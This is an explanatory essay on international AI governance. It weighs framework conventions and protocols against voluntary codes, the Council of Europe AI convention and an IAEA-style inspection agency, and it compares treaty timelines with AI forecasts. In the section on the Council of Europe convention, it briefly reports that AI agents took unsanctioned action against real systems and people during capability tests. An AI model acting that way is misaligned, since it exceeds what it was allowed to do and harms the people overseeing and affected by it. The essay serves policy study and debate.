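# Objections to Governing Advanced AI Through a Framework Convention and Protocols

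## How a framework convention with protocols works, and the proposals for AI

A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared goals, general duties and a process for agreeing more specific rules later. Those rules come in protocols, which are further treaties under the convention that bind only the states that join them. Governments have used this design mostly for environmental problems, such as in the conventions on the ozone layer (1985), climate change (1992) and biological diversity (1992). Since 2024 a few scholars and policy institutes have proposed it for advanced AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors.

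In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety at the General Assembly. According to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), Balakrishnan thought it too late to ask for a safety pause while the United States and China press ahead, and argued for institutions that can set safeguards and standards. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions independent oversight but no particular kind of treaty, so the design is still open.

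### General duties first, protocols later

International law neither defines a framework convention nor prescribes a fixed model. According to *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (Matz-Lück, 2009), such treaties share a basic structure. The convention states the objectives, places broad commitments on its parties (the states that have formally accepted it and are bound by it) and sets up a general system of governance. Separate agreements contain the detailed rules and specific targets, and states may negotiate them alongside the convention or afterwards.

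Even the broad commitments are legally binding once the convention enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. The legal scholars Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), give examples of the usual wording, which requires parties to take "measures" or "steps", or to "develop policies and strategies", towards the treaty's goals. A party that did nothing would be in breach, but it would be hard to show that a party that did very little was.

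The parties to a framework convention review it and negotiate new rules at a regular meeting called the conference of the parties, and a secretariat handles the administration. Under Article 17 of the climate convention, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the secretariat must circulate a proposed protocol at least six months before the session that is to adopt it. Each protocol sets its own conditions for entry into force. Only parties to the convention may join a protocol, and only the states that have joined it take decisions under it. A state can therefore remain in the conference of the parties indefinitely without accepting any protocol.

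A single-issue treaty, by contrast, is a self-contained agreement on one problem, with its detailed duties written in from the start and no process for adding further treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, includes in its own text the duty to accept safeguards, meaning outside checks on nuclear material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty of this kind for AI. It is meant to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, a system that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, which cover verification (the means by which others can check that a state is keeping its commitments), disputes, withdrawal and even narrow military strikes on facilities that break the ban. The draft includes an amendment procedure, but a state that signs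 it takes on the hard duties at once.

Some framework conventions, called hybrid conventions, already contain specific duties on points where states agree. One example, which Villalobos and Maas take from Matz-Lück, is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. It regulates the transport of waste in detail but left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol.

The ordinary law of treaties applies to both the framework convention and its protocols, so states have to negotiate and ratify each protocol much as they would any other treaty. Matz-Lück concludes that framework conventions are "not per se easier to negotiate or more flexible" than other agreements. The convention is usually easier to agree on than the protocols because it requires less of states, and the hard bargaining moves to the protocols.

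### The CIGI proposal

The most detailed plan for AI is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It starts from three tasks that Cass-Beggs and colleagues think no government can manage alone: sharing the benefits of advanced AI, limiting its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about how it should develop. The convention itself would do little more than state an objective (beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity), list principles such as proportionality and preparedness, and create a conference of the parties. They suggest leaving other institutions to the protocols, so that states can agree on the convention quickly.

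Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch nine possible protocols. Three concern benefits: access to AI tools and skills, the use of AI for global public goods, and a fair distribution of productivity gains. Four concern risks: threats to public safety, concentrated control of AI, extremely persuasive AI systems, and military use. The remaining two would set up legitimate ways of deciding on future AI and a worldwide discussion about human-level and sentient systems. The list is illustrative, and they acknowledge that some topics might fit better in separate legal instruments.

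Only the public safety protocol has a worked-out design. It addresses catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to engineer a new pathogen, and loss of human control over AI systems. Among other duties, each state would have to prohibit, anywhere under its effective control, any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety. It would also have to enforce common standards at home and cooperate with verification, including the monitoring of AI facilities. The strictness of the rules for each system would depend on its assessed risk.

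| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule under the proposed protocol |
|---|---|
| Tier one: negligible | No common restrictions; governments regulate or not as they choose |
| Tier two: manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national bodies may issue under global standards |
| Tier three: tolerable | Development and use only inside a joint international laboratory |
| Tier four: unacceptable | No development anywhere until better safety measures bring the risk down |

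A tier-two licence might require an outside safety evaluation and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Tier three moves work into a shared laboratory because companies or countries racing one another may cut corners on safety.

Five bodies would run the scheme. A scientific commission would estimate how risky each type of system is, using tests of its capabilities and rougher proxies such as the computing power used to train it. A council, the political body, would set the boundaries between tiers. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national organisations that apply them, and monitor whether states comply. Only the laboratory would be allowed to train systems above the licensing ceiling, and it would need the council's authorisation. An adjudicator would hear disputes and recommend remedies or penalties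 to the council.

The council would decide how much risk a society will tolerate, which is a political question, and the commission would assess how much risk a particular AI system carries, which is a technical one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare the council's task to setting limits for nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per plant per year. The proposal is weaker on the commission's task, because nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage, while methods for assessing AI systems were, by the group's own account, still at a very early stage. The group proposes regulating on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range, which would also give developers a reason to improve the measurements.

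They want states to adopt the convention and this first protocol as soon as possible and improve both over time, since they saw some chance that AI systems posing global risks would arrive within a few years. A core group of states could start the protocol, though it should eventually apply everywhere. How well this would work depends on which states are in the group. In the harsher of two scenarios they describe, where capabilities advance rapidly and nobody can reliably control the systems, the regime would have to keep computing power from anyone outside it who might build a dangerous model. A core group without the main chip-producing states could hardly do that.

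Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that their plan requires arguably unprecedented cooperation, and they leave open how to persuade states to join bodies that would limit those states' own AI investment. Much of the technology for tracking computing power also needed further research when they wrote. CIGI does not appear to have revised the plan since. Cass-Beggs has worked on related subjects, co-writing *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) and heading the CIGI programme that produced *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

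### A defence with reservations

Villalobos and Maas, both at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, ask the narrower question of whether this type of treaty suits AI at all. They define framework conventions as generally multilateral, law-making treaties with a two-step process, in which "initially underspecified obligations and implementation mechanisms are subsequently specified via protocols". "Law-making" here means that each state owes its duties whatever the other parties do. In arms-control bargains, by contrast, each side often holds back only while its rival does, and a limit on the most capable AI systems might well work the same way. If so, the general duties of a convention would have little effect until states could check on one another.

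Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention on AI may be "the most tractable and appropriate solution", provided it is a hybrid. They would write specific duties into the convention wherever states already agree, and they think agreement is growing that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. They also want some verification from the start, even if it is only a basic system for the conference of the parties to develop later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty options, also counts it as an advantage that the design lets the precision of duties vary with political will and technical certainty.

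Without the hybrid element, Villalobos and Maas are much less confident. They warn that a vague convention might produce an ineffective regime that "creates the illusion of comprehensive international regulation" and crowds out better solutions. Some states might ratify the parent treaty, take the credit, and then refuse every protocol that would put it into practice. This warning is stronger than the usual complaint that vague treaties achieve little, because it implies that a weak convention could be worse than none. Elsewhere in the chapter, they suggest that any agreement is arguably better than none if the alternative is to leave large parts of the field unregulated. These claims conflict, and which one is right depends on whether governments would otherwise be negotiating something better, which the chapter does not settle. Like CIGI, Villalobos and Maas do not appear to have published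 a revised version in 2025 or 2026.

### Why supporters prefer it

The first attraction of a framework convention is its breadth, since governments want different things from AI rules and a broad treaty lets them trade concessions. Villalobos and Maas describe how governments might split without one. The United States and its allies agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while China gathers states of the Global South around a rival treaty on sharing benefits and strict limits on risk. A single convention could cover both agendas, at first in general terms. The AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026 gives this some support. According to Xinhua, participants urged an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, and also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power.

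Supporters also expect one regime to be more coherent than several. AI is a general-purpose technology built through a concentrated supply chain, so separate treaties on safety, military use and trade would all have to deal with the same companies and chips. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) uses similar reasoning to call for one framework instrument with negotiable annexes to unify scattered initiatives. A standing conference also helps weaker states by making it harder for powerful ones to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue. But if states each ratify a different selection of protocols, the regime itself will be fragmented, a risk that Villalobos and Maas acknowledge.

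The last argument for this approach is that it lets states learn as they regulate. When a technology is young, nobody knows its effects well enough to write good rules, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed treaty written in haste could lock in bad rules for decades, since multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Protocols let states wait for evidence on one question while acting on another. The convention on long-range air pollution is a precedent. As Taylor and Bettcher note in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, scientific evidence supported its separate protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) describes the underlying premise as the belief that smaller, more manageable pieces advance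 the overall goal.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the harm won't occur first, and neither group of supporters is willing to assume that about the most dangerous systems. CIGI's plan pairs the convention with a detailed safety protocol from the outset, while Villalobos and Maas put prohibitions in the convention itself. Both keep the slower, evidence-led process for other issues. This combination makes their proposals harder to negotiate than the textbook model but less open to the standard criticisms of it.

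Critics raise three of those objections. First, they say the design is too slow, since protocols have often taken years to follow their parent conventions, and that voluntary codes could be in place much sooner. Second, they say its commitments are too weak, citing exemptions such as the one for national security in the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, and that an international agency with real powers would do better. Third, they say unwilling states can block any protocol under a consensus rule, which lets a decision pass only if no party formally objects. They cite talks on autonomous weapons under the UN weapons convention, where states have done this, and argue that willing states should form small clubs instead.

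## The objection that it is too slow, and voluntary codes as a remedy

Critics who call the design too slow argue that protocols take years to follow their parent convention and that AI systems capable of catastrophic harm may arrive sooner, so binding rules may come too late to prevent that harm. The argument is older than the debate on AI. In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, first published in 2006, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester proposed such a treaty for nanotechnology. Brent Blackwelder, an environmental campaigner, replied that the risks left no time to negotiate one and that a moratorium should come first. In the AI debate, critics use the same worry about time to argue for voluntary codes, which are looser than a treaty.

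### How long protocols have taken

Villalobos and Maas compare the dates on which three conventions and their later agreements entered into force.

| Convention | Later agreement | Time between entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
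| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | About four months |

The longest and shortest intervals are both a little misleading. Paris and Nagoya each followed an earlier protocol under the same convention, so their 22 and 21 years partly reflect how long states waited before returning to the subject. The four months for ozone make the design look faster than it was, because they exclude the three and a half years the ozone convention took to enter into force. States adopted that convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the protocol became binding in January 1989, nearly four years after the convention was adopted. By the same measure, Kyoto took nearly thirteen years, from May 1992 to February 2005.

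The first premise therefore holds even in the best case. Whether the design causes the delay is less clear. Matz-Lück, whose explanation Villalobos and Maas adopt, argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already at a stalemate, so any protocol with specific, enforceable duties will also be slow to negotiate. On this account, a single-issue treaty on the same question would have run into the same disagreement earlier. Abbott and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a convention sets up institutions and procedures that let states add rules faster and more cheaply than by starting a new treaty each time.

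The ozone case fits both accounts. The parties used the convention's procedures, including technical annexes, to add obligations quickly. But the problem was unusually easy to address, because only a few companies made the chemicals and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after states adopted the convention. An AI accident that frightened governments might speed up a protocol in the same way, but governments can't plan on one happening.

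Ratification took more than half of Kyoto's thirteen years. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified. An AI protocol with a lower threshold could take effect sooner, but it would restrain very little without the leading AI powers.

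### A timetable for AI

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a global AI safety framework. It would include measures such as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States could do all of this without a framework convention. If they chose one and met the one-year target, counted from the 23 November call, they would adopt it in late 2027.

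A protocol would start to bind its parties in about 2031 at the pace of the ozone treaties, or in about 2040 at the pace of the climate treaties.

Late 2027 is an optimistic starting point. Governments took 18 months to negotiate the climate convention, as Abbott and colleagues note, and they had a General Assembly mandate to finish it in time for the 1992 Rio summit. Guterres has called on member states to meet a one-year target, but they have not mandated it, and he leaves office at the end of December. According to the Miami Herald, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, did not aim to produce a treaty.

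### When dangerous AI might arrive

The second premise depends on forecasts, which differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the developer Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI itself.

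The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, was 2047.

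Comparing 2027 with 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because AI could automate AI research well before it matched professionals in every office job. The panel's milestone is closer to the second milestone in the AI Futures forecast, AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything. The two groups still disagree about when AI will get that far. AI Futures thinks it could well happen before 2028, while the panel gives an 80% chance that it happens at all and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by 2039.

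Both groups have a track record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The panel, by contrast, has underestimated progress on at least one question. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 fell between three and four hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May. The panel also answered before METR published the estimate that moved the AI Futures forecast, so its dates may be outdated as well as cautious.

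If the 2027 forecast is right, a protocol at the ozone pace would arrive about four years late. Almost any treaty that states began negotiating now would also be late, including a single-issue one, so the objection would not be specific to framework conventions. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it. If the panel's median is right, even a protocol at the climate pace would come a decade early. Waiting would still carry some risk, given the one-in-five chance of the panel's milestone by 2039, the year before that protocol would bind. The choice of treaty design matters most if dangerous systems arrive in the early or middle 2030s, when only a fast protocol would be in force.

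Reaching one of these milestones is not itself a catastrophe. Less capable systems can already help attackers, and rules adopted after a milestone can still govern later systems. How much a delay matters depends on whether the first serious harm can be undone. Villalobos and Maas suspect that AI's global risks may be more immediate, or harder to repair, than those of climate change, so they doubt that states can safely begin with broad duties alone.

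### Ways to make the treaty faster

Supporters have proposed ways to shorten the wait. States could negotiate the first protocol alongside the convention, as CIGI's plan proposes. They could also write the most urgent duties into the convention itself, which is the hybrid approach. The table applies the ozone and climate dates given earlier to each route, again assuming that states adopt the convention in late 2027.

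| Route to the first specific duties | Binding at the ozone pace | Binding at the climate pace |
|---|---|---|
| Convention first, protocol later | 2031 | 2040 |
| Protocol adopted together with the convention | 2029 | 2035 |
| Duties in the convention itself | 2031 | 2029 |

Adopting both treaties together removes the gap between them, but states still need time to ratify them. The 2029 figure also assumes that states would ratify the convention as quickly as they ratified the Montreal Protocol, since a protocol cannot bind anyone before its parent convention is in force. Putting the duties in the convention would save a decade at the pace of the climate treaties but almost no time at the pace of the ozone treaties, because the ozone convention was slow to enter into force. States ratified the climate convention quickly partly because it required so little of them. A convention with real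 limits on AI would probably enter into force after 2029.

All the faster routes also make a late 2027 date harder to meet, because they move the difficult bargaining to the start. A government that will accept an AI safety duty only after long negotiation will want that negotiation whichever instrument contains the duty.

Villalobos and Maas also suggest that the convention list the protocols states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Most framework conventions leave the subjects of their protocols open, so a list would at least spare the parties an argument about what to discuss first. But a deadline for negotiations would not oblige states to agree. The Rio deadline did produce a climate convention on time, but without binding emission cuts. The basic verification system that Villalobos and Maas want from the start might save more time than a deadline, because the conference of the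 parties might be able to develop it without a protocol, which would avoid a second round of ratification.

A detailed single-issue treaty avoids the wait for a protocol, but it is slow to change afterwards. States normally have to ratify an amendment much as they ratified the original treaty, and it binds only those that accept it. Kyoto's parties, for example, adopted an amendment in December 2012 that set a second round of emission targets, for 2013 to 2020. It did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended, because too few of them had ratified it sooner. A treaty that limited AI training by computing power could go out of date much faster, as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing. A framework convention takes longer to produce its first specific rule, but it may produce the second sooner if the parties can update technical annexes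 without a new treaty.

### Voluntary codes

Voluntary codes are soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding. Nobody has to ratify them, and the three main international codes for advanced AI show how much time this saves.

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published its code of conduct for AI developers that October. The code's eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting models against theft. The code had no reporting system until the OECD opened one in February 2025. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. They answered a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD does not inspect them to check their answers. The round therefore showed that some developers were willing to describe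 what they do. Their descriptions are useful for comparing developers but are weak evidence that they comply with the code.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, six months after the first such summit, and four more joined later. Each promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a framework setting out which risks it would treat as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. This is a stronger promise than most framework conventions contain. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

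Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without the safety information it had promised. Google said it was fulfilling the commitments. They don't name a body that could settle the dispute, and companies set their own risk thresholds, so a company can set a lenient threshold and still comply fully.

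Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacks teeth. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, a firmer proposal than the Call's promise of testing "where appropriate".

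Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, as allAfrica reports. Few treaties could grow that fast, because most governments need approval at home before they can ratify. But the first signers did not include Google, Meta, or the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The Call is too recent for any evidence on compliance.

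Supporters of a convention reply that voluntary codes are quick to adopt because they are not binding. Ratification is slow partly because governments examine what they will have to do. A company or government that signs a code can drop it later without breaking the law. Companies are most likely to do so when a safeguard would make them lose their lead over a rival, which is also when the safeguard is most needed. Villalobos and Maas note that critics have called non-binding club initiatives too weak or too narrow in membership.

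The climate convention tested the voluntary approach by including a non-binding aim for industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995, a year after the convention entered into force, its parties judged this aim inadequate and began the negotiations that led to Kyoto. The episode supports the critics' complaint about delay as much as the supporters' reply, because states then needed another ten years to bring a binding target into force.

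If the shortest AI forecasts are right, voluntary codes may be the only international commitments in place when the first very dangerous systems appear, so it would make little sense to give them up while waiting for a treaty. States can also use codes to prepare for a treaty. Abbott and colleagues describe a sequence in which governments begin with non-binding declarations and then negotiate a framework convention and protocols, citing tobacco control as an example. The Seoul promise to halt development above a stated level of risk could become a duty in a first AI protocol, with thresholds that the parties set together. Macron has suggested a quicker way to put pressure on companies, by making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Governments could do this through their own laws, without a treaty, but the principles would then be compulsory for any company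 that wanted to sell in those markets.

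## The objection that its commitments are too weak, and an international agency as a remedy

Critics who call the commitments too weak argue that a framework convention attracts wide membership by keeping them vague. Many governments will accept a duty to take "measures" or "steps" because it requires so little of them. The agreed duty is therefore likely to be no stronger than the least willing state will accept. Supporters answer that general duties only set a minimum, and that ambitious governments can go further. But Villalobos and Maas concede that other governments may treat the minimum as all that is required and put off action on urgent risks. Later protocols are supposed to correct this, but they bind only the states that join them, and a state that is comfortable with a vague duty has little reason to join. Some critics conclude that states should instead create an international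 agency with powers of inspection.

### The Council of Europe convention

The best test case on AI is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention requires parties to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

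Ævarsdóttir (2024) described the convention's main duties in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly shortly before governments adopted the text. Parties must apply principles such as transparency, accountability and reliability, offer remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and identify and reduce risks. Each must report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot penalise a party.

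The scope of these duties varies a good deal.

| Activity | Treatment in the convention |
|---|---|
| Use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | All the duties apply |
| Use of AI by other companies | The state must address the risks, either by applying the convention's duties or by "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Excluded, on the understanding that states respect international law |
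| National defence | Excluded |
| Research and development | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

How the treaty treats companies matters most for advanced AI, because companies build nearly all the leading systems. According to the treaty's explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" can include voluntary ones. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty by encouraging its companies to sign a voluntary code.

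The research exclusion is also awkward, since developers determine much of what a model can do before they release it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite July 2026 reports by the UK AI Security Institute and two developers that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The convention's exception for risky testing might cover cases like these, but it was not written with them in mind.

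The convention also does not ban anything. It asks each party to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and lets that party judge which uses are incompatible with human rights. In Ævarsdóttir's report, the Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed a duty to create mechanisms for imposing bans. The committee also wanted to delete the defence exclusion, but it remained in the convention.

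### How the terms became weaker

The negotiators chose a framework convention deliberately. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preparatory committee compared this form with a more detailed convention in December 2020. The committee thought that detailed duties might be premature, that states would be more willing to join a looser convention, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

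Even within that form, the early drafts were stronger. The first, from June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. It also gave individuals specific rights, including the right to human review and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of the individual rights, and neither was restored.

Civil society groups blamed the weaker duties on the United States, which took part in the talks although it is not a member of the Council of Europe. But Stoyanova found that the influence of individual states is hard to document, because the drafting group met in private and the Council does not publish national positions. The drafts show that the duties became weaker during the talks, but not which government insisted on it. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenary meetings, adds that the drafting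 group settled some of the compromises on scope at the very end, which left the full committee no time for meaningful debate.

It is doubtful whether these concessions secured a wide membership. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed twenty states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. China has not signed. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The climate convention, whose commitments were also weak, received the fifty ratifications it needed in under two years.

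The treaty's membership is also geographically narrow. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the organisation helped to negotiate it, none of them from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. A state from those regions that wants to join now needs the unanimous consent of the parties. Villalobos and Maas regard the narrow membership as a reason not to judge a global convention by the European one.

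Stoyanova argues that the convention's duties are not necessarily weak because they are abstract. The convention has to be read consistently with human rights law, which already obliges states to protect people from harm by private companies, and its principles could help courts develop that law for AI. This defence is strongest in Europe, where individuals can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights. It is much weaker for the United States, Canada and Japan, which are outside that court's jurisdiction. If the convention mostly restates states' existing duties, as Villalobos and Maas think, it is redundant even where courts enforce it.

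The evidence is even less favourable for the most capable systems. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, in the EU and nineteen countries, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They found that negotiating or signing the convention gave jurisdictions no duty directed at general-purpose models. The study examined domestic law and did not assess the treaty itself, whose broad definition of an AI system would include these models. But it shows that a government could ratify the convention and still have no specific rule for the companies that build them.

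The same study suggests that vague duties are also found outside treaties. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Governments that have not bound AI developers at home are unlikely to sign a strong treaty that requires them to do so.

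### Whether weak treaties grow stronger

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that a weak convention is a beginning. In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, Downs, Danish and Barsoom (2000) examined the idea that a treaty should start with many members and modest duties, and that regular meetings and shared science will then lead the members to accept more. They reviewed environmental agreements and found little support for the claim that regimes built this way develop deeper commitments than others.

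The ozone treaties are the obvious counterexample. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out. However, the states that wanted a stronger regime had affordable substitutes by then. Governments do not yet have a comparable way to give up the dangerous forms of advanced AI while keeping most of its economic benefit.

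*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, on subjects from human rights to the environment. Treaties on trade and finance generally achieved their aims, while those in other fields mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results.

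This evidence supports the critics on the need for enforcement, but it does not count against framework conventions in particular. It would apply equally to a single-issue treaty without enforcement, and might not apply to a protocol with enforcement. The evidence also has a selection problem, because states may agree to enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. Adding penalties to a treaty that its members dislike might only persuade them to leave.

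### Firm duties without losing members

The trade-off between breadth and depth is the supposed need to choose between a treaty with many members and one with strong duties. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) used a formal model to argue that the trade-off arises when a treaty holds every member to the same standard. If members may take on different duties, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without lowering what the others have promised.

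The Council of Europe convention allows this for private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's duties to them in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the law it adopted in 2024, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The least willing negotiator therefore did not set the standard for everyone. This flexibility preserved the stronger commitments but added little to them. The EU, for example, has promised to do what its own law already required, and parties may change their declarations at any time.

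Giving countries different duties worked better in the Montreal Protocol, which allowed developing countries ten extra years to comply. It also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining had a practical benefit. The same approach can fail, as it did in the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets only for industrialised countries. The United States Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining a treaty that left developing countries without commitments. States are reluctant to accept different duties when they believe a rival has the easier ones. The United States and China would probably react this way to unequal limits on advanced AI, so they would need roughly equal duties even if other states had lighter ones.

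Supporters' main reply to the charge of weakness is the hybrid convention, which applies Gilligan's idea to topics instead of states. It sets firm duties only where governments agree. Villalobos and Maas, who cite the article, suggest prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could easily misuse.

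Enough agreement is hard to find. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which member states endorsed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can support that phrase while disagreeing about which systems it might rule out. A ban on AI that can plan over long periods would be more contentious now than when Villalobos and Maas proposed it in 2024, because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks. Governments would more easily agree to a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, but it would not limit the development of advanced AI.

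Firm duties would therefore probably keep some states out of the convention, and which states stay out matters more than how many. The Paris Agreement shows the risk of weakening a treaty to gain a particular member. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later withdrew anyway, after the other parties had accepted a weaker agreement to include it.

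Villalobos and Maas propose economic incentives to offset the burden of firm duties. Parties could make access to their markets conditional on meeting international standards for risk management, and could reserve some of the benefits of AI for states that comply. These incentives might attract countries that need chips or access to advanced models. They would have much less effect on the United States and China, which make their own models and control much of what other states would want. A hybrid convention could therefore keep a wide membership but still lack these two states, whose restraint matters most.

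### An agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a stronger alternative. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and accept safeguards. Inspectors compare a facility's records with what they count and measure on site, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, set by the agency at eight kilograms for plutonium, before a state could make a weapon from it. The agency cannot force a state to comply, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

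In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. This authority would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. The following month, Guterres said that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. One of the main tasks of such an agency could be the independent evaluation of advanced models that he called for in November 2026.

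Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and compare its records of training runs with its electricity use. They could also test finished models for dangerous capabilities and examine how well a company protects the model weights. Hardware checks would show them that a large training run had taken place, but they would have to test the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

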